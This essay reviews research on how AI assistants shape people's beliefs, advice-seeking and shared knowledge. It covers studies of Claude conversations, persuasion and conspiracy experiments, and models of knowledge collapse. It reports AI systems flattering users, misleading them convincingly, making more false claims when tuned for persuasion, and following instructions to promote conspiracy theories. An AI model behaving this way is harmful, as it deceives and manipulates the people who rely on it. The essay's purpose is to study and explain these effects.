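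Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine whether the harm is concentrated among certain users, because they looked at each conversation separately, but there are signs that it is. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and the potential for distortion was much more common among vulnerable users. It was also more common among users who were emotionally attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority.

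### Rising rates and high ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also became more common that summer, then less common towards the end of the period.

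The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users were also talking more about relationships and other sensitive subjects, which explains at most part of the rise, because the rates went up within those subjects too. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

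The rise may also come from changes in which conversations people rated. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 ratings are complaints about basic failures, such as broken code, and 20 concern conversations with potential for distortion. If a better model halves the complaints, 750 ratings remain, and the share with potential for distortion rises from 2% to 2.7% even though those 20 conversations are unchanged. Sharma and colleagues could not determine how much each explanation contributed.

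Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation. People who appeared to regret something they had done on Claude's advice gave lower ratings. But people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer who trained a model directly on these ratings would reward it for misleading people convincingly.

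Anthropic's own preference model was better than raw ratings, but by less than one might hope. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to create 360 conversations in which a user invites the assistant to take over or to confirm something doubtful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each and used the preference model to pick the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage Claude from taking decisions away from people.

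In one of the 360 conversations, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old who is having a tantrum because the television is off. Two of the answers say to hold firm. One gives brisk instructions and scored 1.246. The other, which adds that the parent knows the child best and asks how things are going, scored 0.559. If these scores follow the logistic formula, raters would prefer the brisk answer about two thirds of the time.

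The AI grader in this experiment classed the brisk answer as disempowering, but many parents with a screaming child would find it more useful, and it is hard to see what they would lose by following it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes treated identical advice differently just because one answer included a phrase like "but you know best". To that extent it was measuring politeness. (They used different classifiers for the 1.5 million real conversations, though the guidelines for those also leave a lot to the model's discretion.)

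### Missing comparisons

Even a perfect count of these cases would not test whether relying on AI weakens people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone can be disempowered in one situation without losing any of her abilities. The woman who submitted the AI's comment about the forest could still have written her own. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether someone like her could still do so after five years of using an assistant.

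All the conversations were with Claude, and most were with one version, Sonnet 4.5. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users. A companionship app, for example, presumably has far fewer conversations about software and far more about loneliness, so its average rate could be much higher even if its model behaved exactly like Claude.

The study also doesn't compare Claude with human advisers. Friends take sides in quarrels, say that people they have never met are narcissists, and help each other write messages to former partners. If 8% of conversations between friends about relationships carried the same potential for distortion, Claude would be no worse than the advice it replaces. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that AI models are more likely than people to approve of what someone has done. But some of the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, were old by the time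 the results appeared, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining with successive generations of models.

Sharma and colleagues also didn't measure how often Claude improved someone's judgement, so their figures can't show whether its users are better or worse off overall. If a man starts a conversation convinced that his neighbour is spying on him through his television, and Claude persuades him that the set is probably faulty, they record only that the potential for reality distortion was "none".

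## Experiments on whether AI changes opinions and values

Sharma and colleagues could see what Claude told its users, but not what those users would have believed or done without it. Researchers can study this with experiments that randomly assign some people to discuss a subject with an AI and others to discuss something else. The largest such experiments are about political opinions.

### What makes an AI persuasive

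In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to talk to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that no AI had tried to persuade.

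Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change that GPT-4o had produced was still there. The researchers also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change to the model or its instructions | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different further training | 3.5 |
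| Picking the most persuasive of several possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with companies' own models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a kind of preference model to pick, from at least 12 candidate replies, the one it predicted would change the user's mind most. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system.

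Larger models are more persuasive if everything else stays the same. But among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive, and GPT-4o was more persuasive than the much bigger GPT-4.5. A developer's choices can affect persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power.

Scale is also only a rough measure of capability. The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was, and producing relevant claims quickly is a capability.

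The researchers checked 466,769 of those claims and rated 81% as accurate. Changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

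The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making models persuasive. Telling one model to make up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many factual claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could make a model less truthful by rewarding persuasion, without intending it to deceive anyone.

### Contests with human experts

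In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

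The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words every minute and a half, the coached debaters' actual pace, it lost its advantage and only tied with them. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt they had been lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

In another of these experiments, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't be more persuasive than trained people when self-interest is at stake, though they had already dismissed tests with larger sums.

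The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 trial, about 40% of the opinion change was left after one month. If it kept fading at that rate, only a ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, so a small part of the change may be lasting. The comparison is rough, since the trials used different models and the margin of error on the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3.

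### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs hardly respond to evidence.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans and removed possible explanations one at a time. In one study, average belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory with an AI, compared with 1.4 points among those who discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Almost a quarter of those who had leaned towards believing the theory now leaned against it.

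Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, and halving the length of the replies each made no detectable difference. A single message tailored to the person's reasons kept about 79% of the effect. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, in which case belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9.

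People seem to have responded to reasons, as people with good judgement should, which counts against the idea that they simply defer to the machine. But this is useful only if the apparent facts they responded to were true.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, had similar effects in both directions. People's trust in AI also rose more after it had argued for the theory than after it had argued against it.

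Telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. It raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to mislead. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instruction to promote the theories.

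The damage was also reversible. After a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But this correction came immediately, and the researchers already knew which claims were false. Outside an experiment, someone would have to notice the false claims before anyone could correct them.

These results partly support both accounts. People couldn't reliably tell good evidence from bad during a conversation, which is a weakness of human judgement, though not one that AI caused. Whether this weakness harmed them depended on what the developer had trained the model to do and what the researchers told it.

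### Influence through writing suggestions

An assistant can also influence people without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), later research found similar effects on a range of social issues, often without the writers' awareness.

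This experiment is closer than a debate to the risk described by the judgement account, because the users wanted help with writing and had not asked for an opinion. But the researchers chose the assistant's opinion deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly an ordinary assistant favours one side.

### Following personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do with advice they have asked for. A UK-representative sample of 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

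Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, which makes the first figure less striking. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

Following good advice isn't poor judgement, and only 0.09% of the AI's messages were potentially harmful. A filter removed those before anyone saw them.

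People in the UK trial who got advice from an AI had slightly lower well-being straight after the conversation than those who chatted with one about hobbies, and there was no difference at the follow-up. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that short chats on emotional topics improved people's mood at the time, compared with journal-writing. The two findings are compatible if talking to an AI is pleasant but the benefit soon fades. Since everyone in the UK trial talked to an AI, the trial can't show whether they would have done better with a friend or with no advice at all.

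Studies of a single conversation also provide little evidence about regular use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice every day for five days. One group used an AI with no information about them, another used one with a memory of their earlier conversations, and a third used one with a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. In all three groups, people became more willing to take the AI's advice and felt closer to it over the five days.

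People in the first two groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The questionnaire group showed no such drop for friends or experts. The researchers suggest that an AI working from a file of personal data feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person.

This is some of the best evidence that using AI can change how people seek advice elsewhere, but it is weak. No group went without AI, so thinking about difficult relationships could itself have caused the drop. The difference between the groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random. That difference suggests developers could limit the effect. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts longer than the study's five days.

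### Moral judgements and values

In 2023, Krügel and colleagues published one of the first experiments on moral advice from ChatGPT. Participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Of those who first read advice from ChatGPT in favour of sacrificing one person, 63% said it was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it.

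Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, then tested whether ChatGPT's reasons made the difference and found that they didn't. Among the 1,269 participants in the new experiment, the figures were 70% and 27% when the advice came with an argument, and 77% and 23% when it didn't. Attributing the same advice to an unnamed "moral advisor" made no significant difference either.

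Krügel and colleagues think people facing a dilemma welcome any advice as a way out of it. If so, advice should have less effect on questions where people already have firm convictions. The quality of the reasons may matter too. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. People may accept advice without reasons but reject it when they can see that the reasons are poor. Krügel and colleagues collected the trolley results in May 2023, and ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by the time they wrote them up.

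*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer-lasting effects. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and another four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

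The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. Among people it pushed towards leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 it pushed towards strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time, the same direction the chatbot was pushing them. The average for the control scenarios would hide this drift, because falls in high ratings would cancel out rises in low ones. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a larger trial that randomly assigned the direction in which the chatbot pushed would be more convincing.

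Even if the effect is real, the title overstates it. The researchers measured ratings of particular acts, not the principles behind them. Someone might decide that the manager had a good excuse and still think nepotism is wrong. A change in principle should also affect cases the chatbot never argued about, but ratings of the control scenarios hardly moved. Participants also didn't consistently change their minds about how severely to punish the wrongdoers.

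The other trials have the same limitation. They measured agreement with policies, belief in factual claims, or the answer to one dilemma. These are opinions, and AI has clearly changed them. To show a change in values, researchers would have to find that people judged new cases differently and kept doing so for years. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues took a step in this direction for factual beliefs, finding that conversations with the AI also affected belief in conspiracy theories it hadn't discussed.

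### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people who disagree work out a shared position. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does this with two models. One drafts statements from the group's written opinions, and the other predicts which draft the members will endorse. The members then criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part. More than 56% preferred the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system outperformed human mediators and left groups less divided than before. It didn't simply side with the majority, and after members gave their criticisms, it gave minority views more than proportional weight.

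One objection is that agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised around consensus. People can endorse a statement because it is vague, in which case their approval isn't evidence that they understand each other better. Many people may also not want an AI mediator. In a survey of 1,850 Germans described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was helping to run it, though they hadn't seen what the AI could produce.

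### How small shifts could add up

A mediator succeeds when division falls, but less division across a whole society could mean that people are losing the ability to correct each other. Small changes in opinion can matter if they happen to everyone. Suppose opinions on a referendum follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 25 points. In the contest with experts, the effect remaining after ten months was 1.9 points. Moving everyone by that amount would take about 3% of people across the midpoint. That could decide a close vote, but only if everyone had the conversation and every AI argued for the same side.

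Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how opinions might converge without anyone campaigning. Models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people, and then learn from those people again. The researchers suggest that this loop could eventually lock in false beliefs.

In one mathematical model, an AI and n people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, and people adjust their estimates accordingly. But people treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice.

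λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's view, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. One unit of confidence in the AI's answer adds λ₂ to each person's confidence. When the AI learns from the n people again, it gets back λ₁ × λ₂ from each of them, or n × λ₁ × λ₂ in total. If this total is more than 1, confidence grows each time the cycle repeats, even if nobody has learned anything new.

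With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the total is 4, so five round trips multiply confidence about a thousandfold. Real measurements accumulate too slowly to offset this growth, so early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group always settles on the truth if the total is below 1 and never does if it is above 1.

With a billion users, even tiny weights would exceed the threshold if the weight the AI gives each person stayed the same as the number of users grew. If training instead gives all users together a fixed weight c, each person's share is c/n, and the condition becomes c × λ₂ > 1 for any number of users. The danger then comes from training that treats a million people repeating the AI's own opinion as a million independent sources of evidence. The mathematical model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI can learn without relying on people. Qiu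 and colleagues accept that both would work against lock-in.

They also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with different opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On each question, they converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work with opinions expressed in words. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, whereas real people argue with their friends, read the news and sometimes ignore experts.

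Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real-world conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, especially those about morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each time a new model version replaced an old one, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the three replacement dates. When they followed the most active users individually, all six analyses pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary.

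A more basic problem is that they measured which subjects people raised, not what people believed about them. Two users who ask about abortion add the same concept to the data even if they disagree completely. Variety could therefore fall without anyone changing their mind, or stay the same while everyone came to agree.

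## A model in which accurate AI advice erodes shared knowledge

In Qiu and colleagues' model, beliefs go wrong because people count the same evidence twice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that a community could also lose knowledge without anyone making a mistake. In its mathematical model, an AI gives accurate advice and everyone uses it sensibly, yet later generations can make worse decisions than people did before they had the AI.

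### Two kinds of knowledge from the same effort

A doctor needs to know how diseases work in general and what is wrong with a particular patient. Acemoglu and his co-authors call these general and context-specific knowledge. In their model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, just as a list of symptoms is useless to someone who doesn't know what causes them.

People often acquire both kinds at once. When the programmer tracks down a rare bug, she learns how to repair her system, and she also learns something about the tools that would help other programmers if she wrote it up. She gets almost none of that wider benefit herself, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Because of this effect, which economists call an externality, people put less effort into learning than would be best for everyone, even without AI.

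General knowledge also goes out of date, as companies release new tools and new diseases appear. Each generation has to add to it just to keep it at the same level.

In the basic version of the model, the AI gives the programmer information about her own system but nothing new about the tools. She investigates in order to understand her system, so the better the AI is, the less reason she has to investigate for herself. General knowledge gives her more reason to investigate, because she gains more from studying her system when she understands her tools better.

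### The equations

Each person estimates two numbers, one standing for the general facts and one for her own situation. She succeeds only if both estimates fall within one unit of the truth. The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If X is the precision of general knowledge and Y that of context-specific knowledge, her chance of success is

G(X) × G(Y), where G(z) = 2Φ(√z) − 1

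Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An estimate with a precision of 1 falls within one unit of the truth 68% of the time. Raising the precision to 4 increases that share to 95%, and raising it further can increase that share only slightly.

Her context-specific precision is

Y = 1/σ² + λe + τ

Here σ² is the variance of people's situations, so 1/σ² is what she knows before looking into her own situation. Her effort is e, λ is how much she learns from each unit of effort, and τ is the AI's accuracy. Her effort and the AI's advice add to the same total, so one can replace the other.

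Effort costs her e^α/α, where α controls how steeply the cost rises. She works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

λ × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α−1)

The function g is the slope of G. It equals φ(√Y)/√Y, where φ is the height of the bell curve. An increase in general knowledge raises the left-hand side, so she works harder. A more accurate AI raises Y, which lowers g(Y), so she works less.

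General knowledge in the next generation, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + κne) + d

where n is the size of the community that pools its knowledge, κ is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and d is the variance that change in the world adds each generation. The accuracy of the AI doesn't appear in this equation. It affects general knowledge only through people's effort.

### A worked example

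Suppose that σ², λ and κ are all 1, α is 2, the community has 10 members, d is 0.59 and X starts at 1. These numbers are invented, and a "generation" is one round of the model, which could be much shorter than a human generation.

Without AI, each person chooses an effort of about 0.144. Together they add 1.44 to general precision, and 1/2.44 + 0.59 is almost exactly 1, so X stays where it is. People succeed about 49% of the time (0.68 × 0.72).

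When everyone gets an AI with an accuracy of 3, context-specific precision rises from 1.14 to about 4.02, and effort falls to about 0.018. The chance of success rises to 65%. But the community now adds only 0.18 to general precision, so the next generation starts with an X of 0.70. X then falls to 0.57, 0.50 and 0.47, and settles near 0.41. The chance of success falls to 57%, 52%, 50% and 48%, and settles near 45%.

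The fifth generation is the first to succeed less often than people did without AI. If the effort people save is also counted, they become worse off only one generation later, in the sixth, because the effort was a small burden to begin with.

Nobody has a reason to give up the AI, however. In the final state, someone who stopped using it while everyone else continued would succeed only about 34% of the time, despite working much harder. The AI has become more necessary because people have lost knowledge since they started using it.

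A less accurate AI would do more good in the long run:

| Accuracy of the AI (τ) | Success of the first users | General knowledge in the long run (X) | Success in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 49% | 1.00 | 49% |
| 1 | 58% | 0.76 | 52% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.56 | 50% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.41 | 45% |

The first users always prefer the most accurate AI. A company that tested the four versions on those users would release the one that leaves later generations worst off.

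### When knowledge disappears altogether

In the example, general knowledge falls but doesn't disappear. Whether it can disappear depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. This sensitivity, the elasticity of effort, equals 1/(α − 1). It is 1 in the example, so a 1% smaller reward leads to about 1% less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a small stock of general knowledge will dwindle to nothing if the elasticity is above 4 (α − 1 below 1/4).

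The figure of 4 comes from comparing the effort people need to make with the effort they choose to make. Suppose X is already very small, and then halves. The precision lost to change in the world is roughly proportional to X², so people need only a quarter as much effort to replace it. The reward for effort is proportional to G(X), which for small X is roughly proportional to √X, so the reward falls to about 71% of its previous level. If the elasticity is 4, the effort people choose to make falls to 0.71⁴ of its previous level, which is also about a quarter. If the elasticity is higher, chosen effort falls by more than needed effort, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

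With an elasticity above 4 and an AI that isn't too accurate, a community's future depends on how much general knowledge it starts with. Above a certain threshold, people keep learning enough to sustain that knowledge, but below it, less knowledge leads to less effort to learn, which leads to still less knowledge. A more accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond a critical accuracy, no community can sustain its general knowledge, whatever its starting level. The AI still gives excellent advice about each person's situation, but nobody understands enough to use it.

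The change at the critical accuracy is sudden. Just below that level, a community can still have a substantial stock of general knowledge, so people tracking it might see only a moderate decline before a slightly more accurate AI made collapse inevitable.

With an elasticity below 4, general knowledge never disappears completely, but it gets closer and closer to zero as the AI becomes more accurate.

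### Pooling knowledge and limiting accuracy

Better pooling of what people learn always helps in this model. If the community in the example had 20 members instead of 10, long-run success with the most accurate AI would be 53% instead of 45%, slightly better than the 52% the larger community would achieve without AI. Pooling helps because each person's effort benefits more people, and the extra general knowledge gives everyone more reason to learn.

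Pooling has rapidly diminishing returns, though. Where collapse is possible, the critical accuracy in large communities grows only with the logarithm of their size. Growing from a thousand members to a million would therefore only about double the AI accuracy a community could withstand.

It also matters how people pool their knowledge. An AI assistant might seem an ideal way to do it, but Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, show how this can go wrong. In their model, people repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to with the answer of an AI. The AI updates its own answer by the rule

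new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

where a low ρ means that it updates quickly. Suppose that members of a majority group listen mostly to each other, so that their views already count for too much. An AI that updates quickly learns those views, repeats them to everyone, and then learns again from the people it has influenced.

The AI's designers can choose how much weight to give each group, but they don't know exactly who listens to whom. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, no range of weights will reliably improve learning, compared with having no AI, across all the societies it might serve. Such a range exists if the AI updates slowly enough. Local AI systems that each learn about one topic from people who know about it improve learning in every case the researchers consider. Replacing the local systems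 with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. This counts against relying on one assistant with a billion users to pool human knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. Where collapse is possible, they recommend that a regulator first withhold the AI's personal recommendations until general knowledge is safely above the threshold, then permanently cap their accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. The MIT Stone Center's summary for a general audience, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), calls this level the "sweet spot".

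In the worked example, the best cap on accuracy is about 1. It would raise long-run success from 45% to 52%, but the first users would succeed 58% of the time instead of 65%. In medicine, this would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice so that later patients could have better-informed doctors. Such a policy would be hard to defend without much better evidence than a theoretical model.

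A limit on AI accuracy would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no company has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that a company that did so alone would lose customers to rivals. An international limit would require governments to agree on how to measure accuracy and to check each other's compliance. Kallel and El Louadi think better pooling is far more promising, and the model supports this view, since pooling helps later generations without harming the present one.

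### Can AI replace the knowledge that people stop producing?

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which Kallel and El Louadi call the model's most vulnerable assumption. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, whose results any biologist can use. AI might also help people share what they learn, for example by helping a doctor publish a report on a difficult case. Each unit of effort would then add more to general knowledge.

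Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount of precision, s, to general knowledge in each generation:

1/X′ = 1/(X + κne + s) + d

General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, but for any given s, more accurate personal advice still lowers it. In another extension, a more accurate AI also pools human knowledge better. General knowledge still falls towards zero as accuracy rises, unless pooling improves quickly enough. To prevent this with the cost of effort in the worked example, each additional unit of accuracy would have to multiply the AI's contribution to pooling by at least about 1.65.

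We can use the first extension to calculate how much general knowledge AI would have to contribute. In the worked example, people added 1.44 to general precision before they had AI and 0.18 afterwards. To keep X at 1, with people still succeeding 65% of the time, AI would have to add the missing 1.26, which is nearly nine tenths of what people used to contribute.

Mathematics is the best place to look for such an AI. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2022 AI system that discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that much of computing depends on. They also cite more recent systems that prove theorems with the help of proof-checking software.

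These results are new general knowledge that anyone can use, so the assumption that AI only recycles what people already know is false in mathematics. If such systems keep improving, they could plausibly replace much of what mathematicians would have found by themselves.

But mathematics differs from most other fields because a computer can check a proof, so an AI can find out whether it is right without gathering evidence from the world. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce less that is really new where verification is slow or costly.

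Mathematical results also don't go out of date. If d is zero, X can't fall even if nobody makes any effort, so the model predicts no collapse in mathematics with or without AI discoveries. A doctor's general knowledge does go out of date, for example when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, and someone has to notice this in patients. The mathematical discoveries therefore refute the assumption as a general claim about AI, but they come from the field where the model gave least cause for concern.

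AI could conceivably do this noticing too, by analysing hospital records or running experiments. The model would then apply much less well to medicine. How much AI adds to general knowledge in fields like this matters as much as how people's effort responds to AI, and Kallel and El Louadi consider both urgent to measure.

X measures how well people understand the general facts when they make a decision, not how much knowledge exists. A proof that only machines have read adds to what humanity could know, but it doesn't help a person judge whether an AI's recommendation makes sense. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a separate economic model, treats society's ability to check AI output as a public good of this kind. Everyone benefits when many people can spot errors, but each person who leaves the thinking to AI ignores the small loss to everyone else.

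### How much would people stop learning?

Whether total collapse is possible depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to vary between professions. Doctors and lawyers have to pass examinations and can be sued for mistakes, so they will probably keep learning even if an AI answers most of their questions. People who learn only to get a task done, with nobody checking, may stop much sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that mandatory training makes collapse less likely.

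They also consider the case where people can partly separate learning about their own situation from adding to general knowledge. If this contribution grows with e^β instead of e, collapse becomes possible when α − 1 is below β/4. When β is small, even a little effort yields most of the public benefit, so effort must be even more elastic for collapse to be possible.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the response by comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times and tracking how much each team contributes to shared documents and repositories. They also note that people might use the time AI saves to work on harder problems and publish what they find. The model doesn't allow for this. If people did this often enough, AI could increase general knowledge even though people put less effort into each task.

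In the model's equations, the accuracy of AI advice, τ, is constant, and people do worse as the common stock of knowledge shrinks because they understand less. One test the paper proposes is whether AI recommendations get worse as that stock shrinks, which it says the model predicts. The equations don't imply this, so continued improvement in AI advice would not be evidence against the model.

They also point out that Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and that people had similar fears about printing and the internet. Such predictions have repeatedly failed, which is a reason to be sceptical of this one. It isn't a decisive reason because, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, earlier inventions mostly stored and transmitted people's reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning.

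In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins criticises the model's assumption that everyone lives for one period and learns only for her own benefit. Robbins argues that human societies have always included older people who teach. Anthropologists think grandmothers who helped to raise children were important in the evolution of long human lives. A retired engineer who trains apprentices doesn't do it to fix her own system, so an AI that fixes systems doesn't remove her reason to teach. Like s in the extension above, her contribution would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

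This is a good reason to doubt total collapse, but a weaker reason to doubt slow decline. Today's experienced teachers learned by solving problems themselves. If their successors leave those problems to AI, the next generation of teachers may have less to pass on. Robbins's proposal partly addresses this. She wants institutions to create senior jobs in medicine, law, engineering and education for people who evaluate and correct AI-generated knowledge, so that producing reliable general knowledge is their main work rather than a by-product.

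### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions and volunteers answer them. Programmers who search the site later can read the questions, the answers and any warnings that a solution no longer works. Acemoglu and colleagues use posts on the site as an example of the contributions that people might stop making.

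The number of new questions posted each month on Stack Overflow has fallen by more than 99% since March 2014, the site's busiest month. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives monthly totals from the site's public database: 207,169 in March 2014; 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT; and 969 in September 2026. These totals leave out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably larger.

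AI can't explain all of this, since the number had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame the site's moderators, who were quick to close questions and often harsh with beginners. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received unexplained negative scores. But the complaints began long before 2022, and the site still received more than 1.3 million questions that year, compared with about 109,000 in 2025.

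There is better evidence that AI caused the early part of the sharp decline. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which Kallel and El Louadi describe, found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar websites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Unfriendly moderators would not explain why activity fell more where people could use ChatGPT.

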